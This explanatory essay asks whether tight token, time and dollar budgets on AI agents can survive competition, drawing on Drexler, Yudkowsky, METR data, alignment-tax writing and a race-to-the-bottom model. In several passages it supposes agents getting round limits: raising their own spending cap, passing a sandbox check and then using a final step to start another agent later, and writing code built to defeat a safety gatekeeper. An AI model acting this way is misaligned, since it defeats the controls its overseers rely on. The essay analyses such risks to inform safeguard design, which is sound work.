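# Whether tight budgets on AI agents can survive competition as agents run for hours and days

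## What an agent's budget is, and what staying competitive means

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run programs, edit files, search the web or send messages. A budget is a limit on what the agent may use before it must stop. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent one evening to move an old program's tests to a new testing library and get them all to pass, a job that would take her most of the next day. She sets a limit of five dollars and three hours and goes home. By morning, either the agent has finished or the software running it has stopped it partway, with half the tests moved and a message saying which limit it reached.

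People who worry about agents acting unsupervised like such ceilings, because an agent that has to stop can do only a limited amount before someone checks on it. Some expect the ceilings to last because they sacrifice little and buyers want them anyway, since buyers like a predictable bill and most jobs have an end. Others expect sellers to raise or remove any ceiling that makes an agent less useful as soon as a rival offers the same agent without it.

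The agent works in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model its instructions and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a request, such as opening a file or running the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments often shorter than a word, and sellers commonly bill by the token. Because the model rereads the record at every step, the total number of tokens it reads grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent reads about 2.6 million tokens over 50 steps and about 10 million over 100, unless the program shortens the record along the way.

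A run is one uninterrupted stretch of this, from start or wake-up to stop. A budget can measure a run in tokens (or the computing behind them), clock time, number of actions, or money. The software company Docker has an agent tool that accepts all four. *Budget*, a page of the tool's manual, gives sample limits of 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes, and the tool has a separate limit on passes through the loop. The agent in the arithmetic above would reach 100,000 tokens at about its tenth step.

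How tightly a budget limits a run depends partly on how it is metered. Docker's tool checks its limits between steps, so a run can overshoot by the step in progress. Several agents working under one budget share a single allowance. If each had its own, a run could multiply its spending by splitting into more agents. There is no budget unless the user sets one.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sells a dollar cap on its hosted agents. The cap, described in Anthropic's *Session budgets*, covers tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at 8 cents an hour. Three hours of running time cost 24 cents, so a five-dollar cap mostly limits tokens. When the agent reaches the cap, it pauses with its files intact and resumes once the owner raises or removes the cap. Docker's tool ends the run instead, and the user has to edit a settings file to allow more. Claude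 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has a dollar cap for unattended use. The developer who blogs as LinuxJedi wants one for the usual reason, to keep a script from wasting money, but asks what happens to the job when the money runs out, which the manual doesn't explain.

All these products check the budget outside the model. A prompt instruction to keep spending under five dollars doesn't count as a budget here, because the model may not follow it. A budget is tight if it stops a noticeable share of runs. If the developer's jobs usually cost two dollars, a fifty-dollar cap isn't tight, because it will almost never stop one.

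### A bounded goal and a bounded allowance

Writers on AI safety were thinking about bounded jobs well before coding agents were on sale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a "genie", an AI that carries out one order and then waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term aims. *Task-directed AGI*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its user questions before and during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job takes. Describing one job safely may also be easier than describing everything people value.

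Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in the field, made the idea exact by defining a Task, in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. His example of the sorcerer's apprentice shows that a deadline is not enough to make a goal a Task. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise, so a few buckets are enough for the top score. But a broomstick that maximises its *expected* score keeps pouring, because its cameras might be faulty and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Another bucket might raise the probability from, say, 0.999 to 0.9999, so it pours as hard as it can until 1 pm and floods the workshop.

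Yudkowsky's repair changes the rule of choice. The broomstick accepts any plan π with E[U | π] ≥ 0.95, where U is the score and E its expected value, carries that plan out and does no more. (A plan that floods the workshop would still pass, so he thought further safeguards necessary.)

A budget works differently. Leave the broomstick as greedy as before, but allow it ten buckets. It pours all ten and stops, because there is no eleventh. The ceiling limits the damage without touching the goal, and it falls at ten even when the cauldron needed twelve. The argument over whether budgets can survive competition is about ceilings of this outside kind. They are also much easier to install. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes how hard it is to limit an AI's powers selectively: a general system has no separate module for cars and another for planes that a designer could set to different strengths. A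 meter on tokens or dollars avoids that problem by counting everything alike, useful or not. (Bostrom's word for limiting a system's faculties was "stunting".)

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised the objection from competition early, in the discussion under the page on task-directed AI. He compared the genie with an agent that predicts what its user would say and asks only now and then. The genie needs a person at every medium- or long-term decision, he argued, which would soon become impractical and leave it "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage". Yudkowsky did not expect the genie to be at a disadvantage in computing, and he thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build. They were discussing hypothetical systems far beyond today's agents, but Christiano's concern about human attention also applies to a budget that only a person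 can renew. The obvious way to remove that demand on people is to let software grant the renewal.

### Human time, clock time and tokens

The developer's job would take her a day and might take the agent two hours. It can also be measured in tokens, which depend on how many steps the agent takes and how many copies of it work at once. Arguments about budgets often confuse these three measures, mainly because the best-known measure of agents' progress is in hours.

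That measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, or estimates their times, then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. In simple form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

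where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon: at t = h the model succeeds half the time. With β = 1, it would succeed four times in five only on tasks a quarter as long.

Time horizons have grown fast. In January, using a release with more long tasks, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the latter with a wide margin of error (170 to 729 minutes). Horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, and by May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),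 draw on much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment, and METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

It is less clear how much the hours mean. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that extrapolating METR's figures greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can manage.

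Even taken at face value, a longer horizon does not show that runs must get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading, because the horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person sixteen hours in a little over three, and a faster model would need less time. METR also counts only work that nobody can easily split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A firm can give each of those problems its own short run.

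In actual use, runs are shorter still. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These were interactive sessions, so they are weak evidence about jobs left to run overnight. The growth was all in the longest runs, which a ceiling would affect first.

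An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked alone for more than 30 hours on a chat application, a claim Rodriguez repeats in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's horizon for the same model was 122 minutes on the older set of tasks. Both figures can be right, because the first is how long the model ran on a single showpiece and the second is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

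METR's test runs have token and time limits, but METR tries to keep these limits from constraining the model, and its staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. The published horizons therefore cannot show how much a tight budget would reduce performance.

### What "competitive" means

A budget is competitive if a seller who keeps it does not lose buyers to one who drops it. That depends on the safety tax, which is the capability, money or time a user loses because of a safeguard. Suppose a budget stops ten of a developer's hundred jobs. Six would have succeeded with more time, and four were making no progress. The tax is the loss of the six jobs, or the effort of renewing them, minus the money saved by stopping the other four. If those four would have wasted enough money, the developer is better off with the budget and has a reason to keep it. If nine of the ten would have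 succeeded, a rival could attract the developer by offering an agent without the budget.

Competitive pressure also depends on who sets the cap. Docker and Anthropic both leave it to the user, who can choose not to set one, so neither should lose customers over it. A seller that imposes a cap on every customer does face pressure. So does a buyer that caps its own agents, because it is usually selling something too. For example, a software firm that caps its agents at three hours competes with firms that let theirs run all night.

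Budgets can survive without being tight. Docker's and Anthropic's products both have budget settings, but these aren't evidence that budgets are tight, because a user can set the cap at any level and, with Anthropic's, raise it in the middle of a job.

Budgets may also fail to limit total spending or harm. Anthropic lets customers attach a cap to a deployment, a standing arrangement that starts sessions, but the cap applies to each session, not to the total. With a $20 cap and one session an hour, the bill can reach $480 a day without any session exceeding its budget. An always-on agent, which keeps waking on timers or events, could therefore work indefinitely even if the cap often stopped individual sessions. Money is also a poor measure of harm. The developer's $5 budget would limit how many tests the agent could rewrite overnight, but a command that deletes the company's customer records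 might cost less than a cent.

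## The case that budgets are a cheap and lasting safeguard

The developer chose her five-dollar limit to save money, and people who expect budgets to last base their case on motives like hers. They argue that most paid work has an end, as her test migration does. Buyers want to know the bill beforehand, so they will ask for limits whether or not they worry about safety. A meter can enforce a limit without anyone understanding the model's goals. Dividing a big job into limited pieces adds little burden, because managers like to check progress anyway. If all this is true, ordinary commercial motives are enough to keep the safeguard in place, and a seller loses nothing by keeping it.

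The engineer Eric Drexler gave the fullest version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), though he wrote it before anyone sold agents with dollar caps. Yudkowsky argued that limits could make an advanced AI safer and listed obstacles to building them, but unlike Drexler, he did not claim that the market would keep them.

### Drexler's services

Drexler expected AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, whereas writers on AI safety had mostly pictured a single general agent pursuing its own goals. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually cover any task without containing one agent that does everything. Drexler's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) describes a service as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He says in the talk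 that some services are agents. A self-driving car, for example, has to plan and act, but its job is bounded.

Many people feared that the harder developers optimised a system, the more dangerous it would become. Drexler argues that the opposite holds for a bounded task, provided the developers count resources and side effects as costs. His comparison is with vehicles: a race car can't carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. One can write the idea as a score that developers try to make as high as possible:

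V − λR − μS

Here V is the value of the finished task, R is the resources the system uses, S is its unwanted side effects, and λ and μ are the weights developers give to R and S. Raising the score removes computing that doesn't help with the task. Drexler writes that components optimised this way "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

He also thinks developers can control systems they don't understand, by controlling what goes in. A system can't use information it was never given, or pass it to another system. Because a computer's memory is separate from its program, developers can have a system do one job and retain nothing from it. He expects competition to help, because a competitive system has to deliver results with limited time and resources, which gives its developers a reason to cut whatever the task doesn't need.

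Drexler disputes two common reasons for expecting developers to build general agents with open-ended goals. He argues that self-improving AI need not turn into such an agent, because AI can speed up AI research through many separate tools without any system rewriting itself. He also doubts that a general agent would be too valuable to resist. Customers pay for a service and care about its quality, reliability and cost, he argues, and a developer who can already supply any service on request gains little by combining them all in one agent. Still, he grants that curiosity and old ambitions will tempt people to try, and he thinks general agents are likely to arrive "unless actively prevented". This is a large concession, because if laboratories build open-ended agents for reasons other than customer demand, customers who want bounded work won't stop them.

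Competition might also push people to hand over their decisions to AI. Drexler accepts this where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He doubts it for strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose one of them. Plans developed slowly can also allow for fast action. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a very quick counterstrike. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

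That argument is about who decides, and he doesn't apply it to budgets, but it helps show when a budget that only a person can renew would be a handicap. The developer's migration can wait until morning for another five dollars, but an agent defending a company's servers from an attack at 3 am can't wait that long. Its owner could approve a larger emergency allowance in advance, much as the nuclear planners do.

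In his later writing, Drexler fits language models into the same scheme by proposing "open agencies", in which some models draft plans, others criticise them, and agents carry out the chosen plan under schedules and budgets. The same powerful model could fill every role, so dividing the work doesn't mean using weaker models. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where units worked on tasks "with defined scopes and budgets" and no single person understood everything. He argues that finishing an assignment on time and on budget is not an open-ended objective, so it gives an agent no reason to seek power.

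The same essay claims that optimisation means minimising the use of resources. A commenter under *How and why to read Drexler on AI* calls this "just flatly false" and gives the example of a salesman who wants to sell as much as possible. The claim is false of optimisation in general, because it holds only when someone has already decided to give resource use some weight by setting λ above zero.

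Even a bounded task can give an agent a reason to want more resources. Suppose the migration needs seven dollars and the cap is five. An agent bent on finishing would do better with two more dollars, and better still if it could raise the cap itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a broomstick told to fill a single cauldron floods the workshop. The case for budgets therefore depends on both a task with an end and a meter the agent can't access.

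### Does work come in bounded pieces?

Drexler expected cost to keep systems narrow. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle, because the extra ability would cost money. Developers instead built general models. A single language model now translates, writes code and plans trips, partly because one expensive round of training can serve every customer. This doesn't refute Drexler on tasks, since people still give these models particular jobs, but it suggests that cost pressure may not favour the most limited option.

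Some jobs have an end set by what the customer wants, such as a tax return's filing date or a manual's last page, no matter who does the work. Other jobs were short only because the models were weak. In 2023, when time horizons were only a few minutes, a programmer who wanted a working program had to ask a model for a function or two at a time. As models improve, she can ask for more of the program at once, and the old stopping points disappear.

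Some paid work never finishes. A company wants its servers monitored and its customers' questions answered for as long as it stays in business. It can divide this work into shifts or individual requests, but it chooses where each piece ends, and the pieces together may still add up to endless work.

Drexler argues from examples, which can't establish what share of paid work is bounded. Bounded jobs can also be enormous. Developing one new drug is bounded, but a sensible budget for it might run to years and many millions of dollars. So even if most work is bounded, that gives us reason to expect some ceiling on most runs, but not necessarily a tight one.

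### Where the person paying would put the ceiling

Buyers also have reasons unrelated to safety to want limits. In its engineering guidance *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers to set a maximum running time, a token budget, a memory allowance and conditions for giving up before an agent starts. An agent that delegates to other agents should pass on what remains of its own budget. Otherwise, AWS warns, long-running agents "drift into exploration that never quite terminates", and the customer pays for computing that produces nothing of value.

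AWS advises customers to limit their agents to avoid waste and poor return on investment. Because AWS sells computing and might profit when agents run longer, its advice suggests that the worry about bills is real. It doesn't show how many customers follow the advice.

Some of AWS's advice also serves safety. When agents often hit their limits, AWS recommends giving them narrower jobs or using smaller sub-agents rather than raising the limits. But when limits never stop a run, it recommends loosening them. This is harmless for cost control but a mistake for safety, because a limit that never interferes with normal work can stay in place without harm and might stop an agent that goes badly wrong.

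AWS also suggests, for one of its systems, that the parent agent's remaining budget can go in the child agent's instructions. A limit that exists only in those instructions isn't enforced. That may be good enough for accounting, since a company controlling its monthly bill can tolerate an occasional overrun, but a safety limit has to hold even for the agent least likely to obey it.

The two motives can also lead to different ceilings. Suppose the migration is worth $40 to the developer. She gains from spending another dollar as long as it has more than a 2.5% chance of finishing the job, because 2.5% of $40 is $1. Suppose each extra dollar of running also brings a 1-in-10,000 chance that the agent will do $10,000 of damage to her customers. That adds $1 of expected damage, so the chance of finishing must exceed 5% to justify continuing. She has a reason to stop at 5% if she must compensate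 the customers. Otherwise she will continue until the chance falls to 2.5%, and the extra running will benefit her at her customers' expense.

A fixed dollar cap restricts an agent less as token prices fall. If the price halves, an unchanged five-dollar cap lets the agent do roughly twice as much, with twice the opportunity for damage.

Drexler saw that market prices might not give computing the right weight. He writes that the weight "need not reflect external economic costs" and that developers can choose it to shape the system. In the formula above, they would set λ higher than the market price. That may well make the system safer, but someone then gives up useful work. The safeguard is free only to the extent that buyers would limit computing anyway to save money.

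Efficiency also doesn't cap what a single run can spend. A developer who cuts the cost of a typical job from two dollars to one has done what Drexler predicts, but without a limit, a rare run that goes wrong can still cost $500.

### What a deadline makes it possible to check

The argument is stronger on enforcement. A meter stops honest and deceptive agents at the same limit, as long as they can't tamper with it, so whoever installs it doesn't need to know which agents are deceptive.

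A deadline also has a mathematical advantage, which Pérez-Acle (2026) works out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines a gatekeeper who receives small programs from an AI assistant, can read their code, and has to decide which of them may run. One rule is that a program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden action.

A program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. So nobody can certify today that the program is safe, even though it is short and easy to read. By watching long enough, the gatekeeper can catch every program that opens the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules can clear every safe program and no unsafe ones, if each clearance needs evidence that a machine can check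 in finite time. Such rules would make it possible to work out whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that for every program.

If every program can run for at most a million steps, the gatekeeper can run the Goldbach program for that long in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage, see that the safe stays shut, and let the program through. The gatekeeper now only has to find out whether a program will do harm within a million steps, rather than whether it ever will, and anyone with enough computing power can do that.

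The answer may not come quickly, though. One might hope for a gatekeeper clever enough to read the code and decide in a fraction of the time. Pérez-Acle shows that no gatekeeper can always do this and always be right. For a limit of T steps, he builds a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the verdict is "safe", it opens the safe; if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives with enough steps to spare is therefore wrong. On a standard model of a computer, the time t that a reliable gatekeeper spends on this program satisfies

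t ≥ (T − a)/c − ℓ

where a and c don't depend on T, and ℓ is the length of what the gatekeeper has to read, which grows only with the logarithm of T. Double a long time limit, and the minimum checking time roughly doubles too. In the worst case, then, checking the code can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox.

A faster gatekeeper has to make mistakes or sometimes give no answer, which may be tolerable. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that a short trial usually gives the right answer, because few programs defeat the check unless someone designs them to. Safety researchers worry about that exception, in which a capable model writes code to get past a check. The gatekeeper could reject every program it can't quickly clear, but it would also reject some useful ones.

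The cap is cheap, but the full check it makes possible, rehearsing every run to the end, would roughly double the computing bill. A buyer who set the cap to save money has a good reason to skip the rehearsal.

Agents are also harder to test in a trial run than the programs in the theorem, which run in an environment that never changes. The developer's agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, and if it deals with live websites or customers, a sandbox can't reproduce exactly what it will encounter. The check also covers only what happens before the deadline, so an agent could pass it and still use its last step to set a timer that starts another agent later.

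### What it costs to divide the work

Drexler discusses a thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and it steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. He replies that nobody sensible would run cancer research as a single job. Developing even one treatment takes several kinds of expertise, managers have to compare competing proposals, and the law usually requires human oversight of clinical work. He says this oversight is already part of the task, so adding it isn't extra work for the AI system's developers.

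Drexler makes the same point about large projects in general. He argues that merging planning, work and auditing into one opaque process would be very expensive and would not really simplify anything. He makes an exception for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving, where a single agent may be efficient and harmless.

The argument is convincing for drug development, where the reviews already exist. It is weaker for the developer's migration, which she would otherwise do alone, with nobody checking her work until the end. Pausing the agent need not itself cost much. AWS recommends stopping after planning, after gathering information and after each major phase, and saving the agent's state so it can resume without starting over. But AWS leaves open whether a person or a program decides whether to continue. If a program decides, the pause may save money without anyone having looked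 at what the agent did.

If the developer reviews the agent's work herself, the time this takes depends on how small the pieces are. Say the migration would take her seven hours by hand and each review takes 15 minutes. She would spend an hour reviewing if the work were divided into four pieces, but seven hours if it were divided into 28, at which point using the agent would save her no time.

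## The case that budgets will be loosened whenever they cost capability

The developer will give her agent a few large tasks rather than many small ones, because each review takes up her time. People who expect budgets to loosen think that buyers and sellers everywhere face a similar choice and will make it the same way.

The argument starts from the claim that longer runs finish more valuable work. Buyers can see that work but not the accidents a tighter budget would have prevented, so a seller that loosens its budget takes customers from sellers that don't. Nothing slows this change, because a budget is a number its owner can change in a minute. If all this is right, a tight budget lasts only where it doesn't put its owner at a disadvantage.

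### A hundred jobs

A hypothetical firm's agents attempt 100 jobs, and customers pay $200 for each one finished. Under a tight cap, the agents finish 60 jobs and bring in $12,000. Under a looser cap, they finish 75 and bring in $15,000, but the firm spends $800 more on running them, so loosening the cap raises its profit by $2,200.

Suppose the looser cap also adds a 0.1% chance, on each job, of an accident that does $1 million of harm. Over 100 jobs the expected harm is

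100 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

which is about 45 times the gain. Counting everyone's losses, the tight cap is far better. But the firm counts only the harm it will have to pay for. If it bears a share f of the total, it gains by loosening when

f × $100,000 < $2,200

that is, when it bears less than 2.2% of the harm.

The firm may not know it is making this trade. The chance that 100 jobs pass without one of the extra accidents is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%, so about nine in ten firms that loosen their caps will see 15 more finished jobs and no extra accidents. Even after 1,000 jobs, more than a third will have had no extra accident. A manager who looks at her own records will usually conclude that the looser cap is safe, and a firm that kept the tight cap has no record of the accidents it avoided.

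The gain also puts pressure on rivals. The firm could cut its price by about $29 a job and still earn what it earned before. A rival that finishes only 60 jobs would lose about $1,760 by matching that price. The rival can raise its own cap that afternoon without writing new software. It could lower the cap just as quickly after an accident, but by then its customers may rely on jobs that agents can finish only under the looser cap.

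### Too little and too much

Bostrom described an early form of the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The chapter on limiting what an AI can do covers four methods, which IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists as boxing, incentive design, stunting and tripwires. Stunting means restricting the system's abilities or its access to information. The difficulty Bostrom raises, as a reader explains it in *Superintelligence 13: Capability control methods*, a page from an online reading group on the book, is deciding how much to stunt the AI. An AI that is stunted too little can improve itself until the limit no longer holds it, while too much stunting makes it useless.

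A budget has to be large enough that customers will still buy the agent, but too small for the agent to do serious harm. Competition raises the minimum that customers will accept, because an agent that stops after an hour's work is hard to sell when others finish a day's. Better models may lower the amount needed to do serious harm, because they get more done for each dollar. These changes could leave no budget that meets both conditions.

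Bostrom was writing about a superintelligent system that might escape all control. For today's agents, a budget makes serious accidents less likely but doesn't rule them out, since even a one-cent command can delete a company's records. A firm that raises its cap a little therefore doesn't cross a clear threshold between safe and unsafe budgets.

### Why buyers might prefer fewer limits

The best-known argument that the market will reject limited AI comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could remain a "tool", like a map program that suggests routes and leaves the driving to a person. Branwen argues that systems that act for themselves will beat such tools on both cost and intelligence.

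The argument that tight budgets reduce capability rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. As programs improve, people become the main source of delay.

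The same arithmetic applies to a budget that only a person can renew. An agent that uses up its tokens in two hours and then waits half an hour for someone to approve more spends a fifth of its time waiting. If a new model works ten times as fast, it uses up the same tokens in 12 minutes, still waits half an hour, and spends 71% of its time waiting. The owner then has a much stronger reason to raise the budget, although the reviewer is no slower. Or she might keep the budget and start approving renewals without looking. Gwern describes something close to this in the American drone programme, which struggled to hire enough pilots and showed signs of turning the ones it had into rubber stamps.

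A budget ceiling requires no human attention until an agent reaches it. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered huge losses when its software went wrong, and suggests that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people checking each trade. An automatic limit on losses would not have slowed trading as those checks would. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring people to renew budgets frequently than against the ceiling itself.

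Gwern argues that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what to look at, what to try and how long to keep computing. He adds a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever the tool does, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. The same reasoning applies to budgets, since an agent with a ten-dollar cap can do everything it could do with a five-dollar cap and stop at five dollars.

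The proviso matters more for budgets, because agents don't always know when to stop. If an agent drifts in the way AWS warns about, a bigger allowance mostly raises the bill. Some of Gwern's own examples even show that choice can save effort. A trial that can end early may need only a fraction of the subjects of a fixed-size trial, and some neural networks learn to use more of a fixed allowance on the hard parts of a problem. By the same logic, a firm could drop its cap on each job but keep one on all 100 together, so that money saved on easy jobs could go to hard ones. Competition might then remove the limit on single runs but not the limit on total spending.

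Gwern grants that law and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". He was right that companies would build them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that laboratories make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But Docker's and Anthropic's customers can buy an agent and put a cap on it, so the success of agents doesn't show whether the caps will last.

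### The tax on safety

The safety tax is also called the "alignment tax", the name used in the EA Forum's entry on the subject. In a similar entry for the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to choose the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, the safe system can do nothing, so people must either use the unsafe one or go without AI. The invented firm is in between, with a tax of $2,200 per 100 jobs.

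Both entries credit Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get people to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping groups agree to pay it together. The other is to reduce it. For budgets, paying the tax would mean that firms accept 60 finished jobs when they could have 75, perhaps after their competitors promise to do the same. Reducing it would mean helping the agents finish more jobs under the same cap. If better software lets them finish 72 jobs under the tight cap, while the looser cap still gets 75 for an extra $800, the firm has no reason to loosen the cap.

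That improvement may not last, because customers who see agents finish their old jobs on small budgets are likely to bring harder ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Carlsmith argues more generally that developers have strong incentives to make the best systems more capable, so any safety method that relies on keeping capability down risks becoming obsolete. He suggests that developers could still get some value from such a method by using limited systems, while they remain good enough, to help find safeguards that will work on stronger ones. On that view, a tight budget could be worth having even if it lasted only a few years.

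Carlsmith also considers giving an AI only short-term objectives. A system whose objectives extend only to the next hour has little reason to deceive its developers or gather resources for a benefit that comes years later. He thinks this could help, but expects people to want AI for work that requires planning over months or years, such as running factories, managing experiments and winning elections. Short-term systems could each do part of this work while people combined the results, but he expects competition to push those people out as they increasingly slow the work.

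His concern is how far ahead an AI's goals reach, not how long it runs. An agent could spend a month translating an archive with no goal beyond the current page, or spend one minute on a step in a ten-year plan. His argument applies to budgets only where long-term goals require long runs, and many such goals may not. A factory manager who wants a yearly plan could have one agent write it in a short run and another revise it each Monday.

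### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitive part of the argument mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.

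The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins with an AI that works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures "enmity", from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. No team gains by changing its safety alone once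 the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(en) if μ < en, and s = 1 otherwise.

When e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each settle on a safety level of s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

The formula also has a good outcome, though people who cite the race usually have the bad one in mind. When μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. A large μ means the teams' abilities differ a lot compared with what any of them can gain by dropping its precautions. For budgets, that would be a market in which a better model attracts far more customers than a looser cap does. The formula therefore predicts that teams will loosen budgets when doing so gives them a large enough advantage, which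 is a weaker claim than that they will do so whenever a budget reduces capability at all.

Knowing more about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. At lower enmity, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. Sellers of agents can try one another's products and read the same test results, so their market is closer to the public case.

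Unlike the race in the model, the agent market has room for many sellers, so the maker of a slightly worse agent keeps some customers and has less reason to take risks. But a team in the model suffers fully from any disaster it causes, whereas a firm that loosens its cap may leave nearly all the harm to others. A reader in *AI arms race*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need at least some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. That is a reason to keep safeguards against agents that ruin the customer's files, but it gives little support to a budget that stops an agent that was working well.

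If a race takes some time, Armstrong and colleagues expect it to work like a ratchet, with each team trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others. In the agent market, a three-hour limit might become four hours, then six, then a whole night, without any single increase looking reckless.

### When firms would keep the tight cap

The worked example assumes that somebody else pays for most accidents, which is often false. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He also notes that drug companies gain a lot by being first to market, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because customers, regulators and the courts keep standards up. Much smaller losses would deter the firm in the example. If it expected to bear even 3% of the harm, through damages or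 lost business, the expected cost of loosening would be $3,000 and it would keep the tight cap.

Firms may not expect to bear that much. The victim of an accident would have to show that the firm was to blame, perhaps by proving that a shorter run would have prevented it. The firm would also have to believe in the 0.1% risk beforehand, when it has probably recorded no accidents. And a firm can't pay out more than it owns. A firm worth $20,000 would pay at most 2% of the harm from a $1 million accident, so it would be slightly better off loosening its budgets even if the law made it liable for all the harm. Boeing was able to pay for its crashes, but the prospect of paying had not prevented them.

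Large buyers have more reason to be careful, and some power to act on it. A bank that uses agents on its own accounts would suffer much of the harm itself and could have to pay damages for the rest. If it bore all the harm in the example, loosening the cap would leave it $97,800 worse off on average. It could override the seller's default with its own cap, and it might refuse to buy an agent without a cap setting. But a bank's cap limits only the bank's agents. Carlsmith points out that as more organisations gain access to a technology, the chance grows that some will be overconfident or have little to lose. Those that spend less on safety may also advance faster, so the least careful organisations could end up with the most powerful systems.

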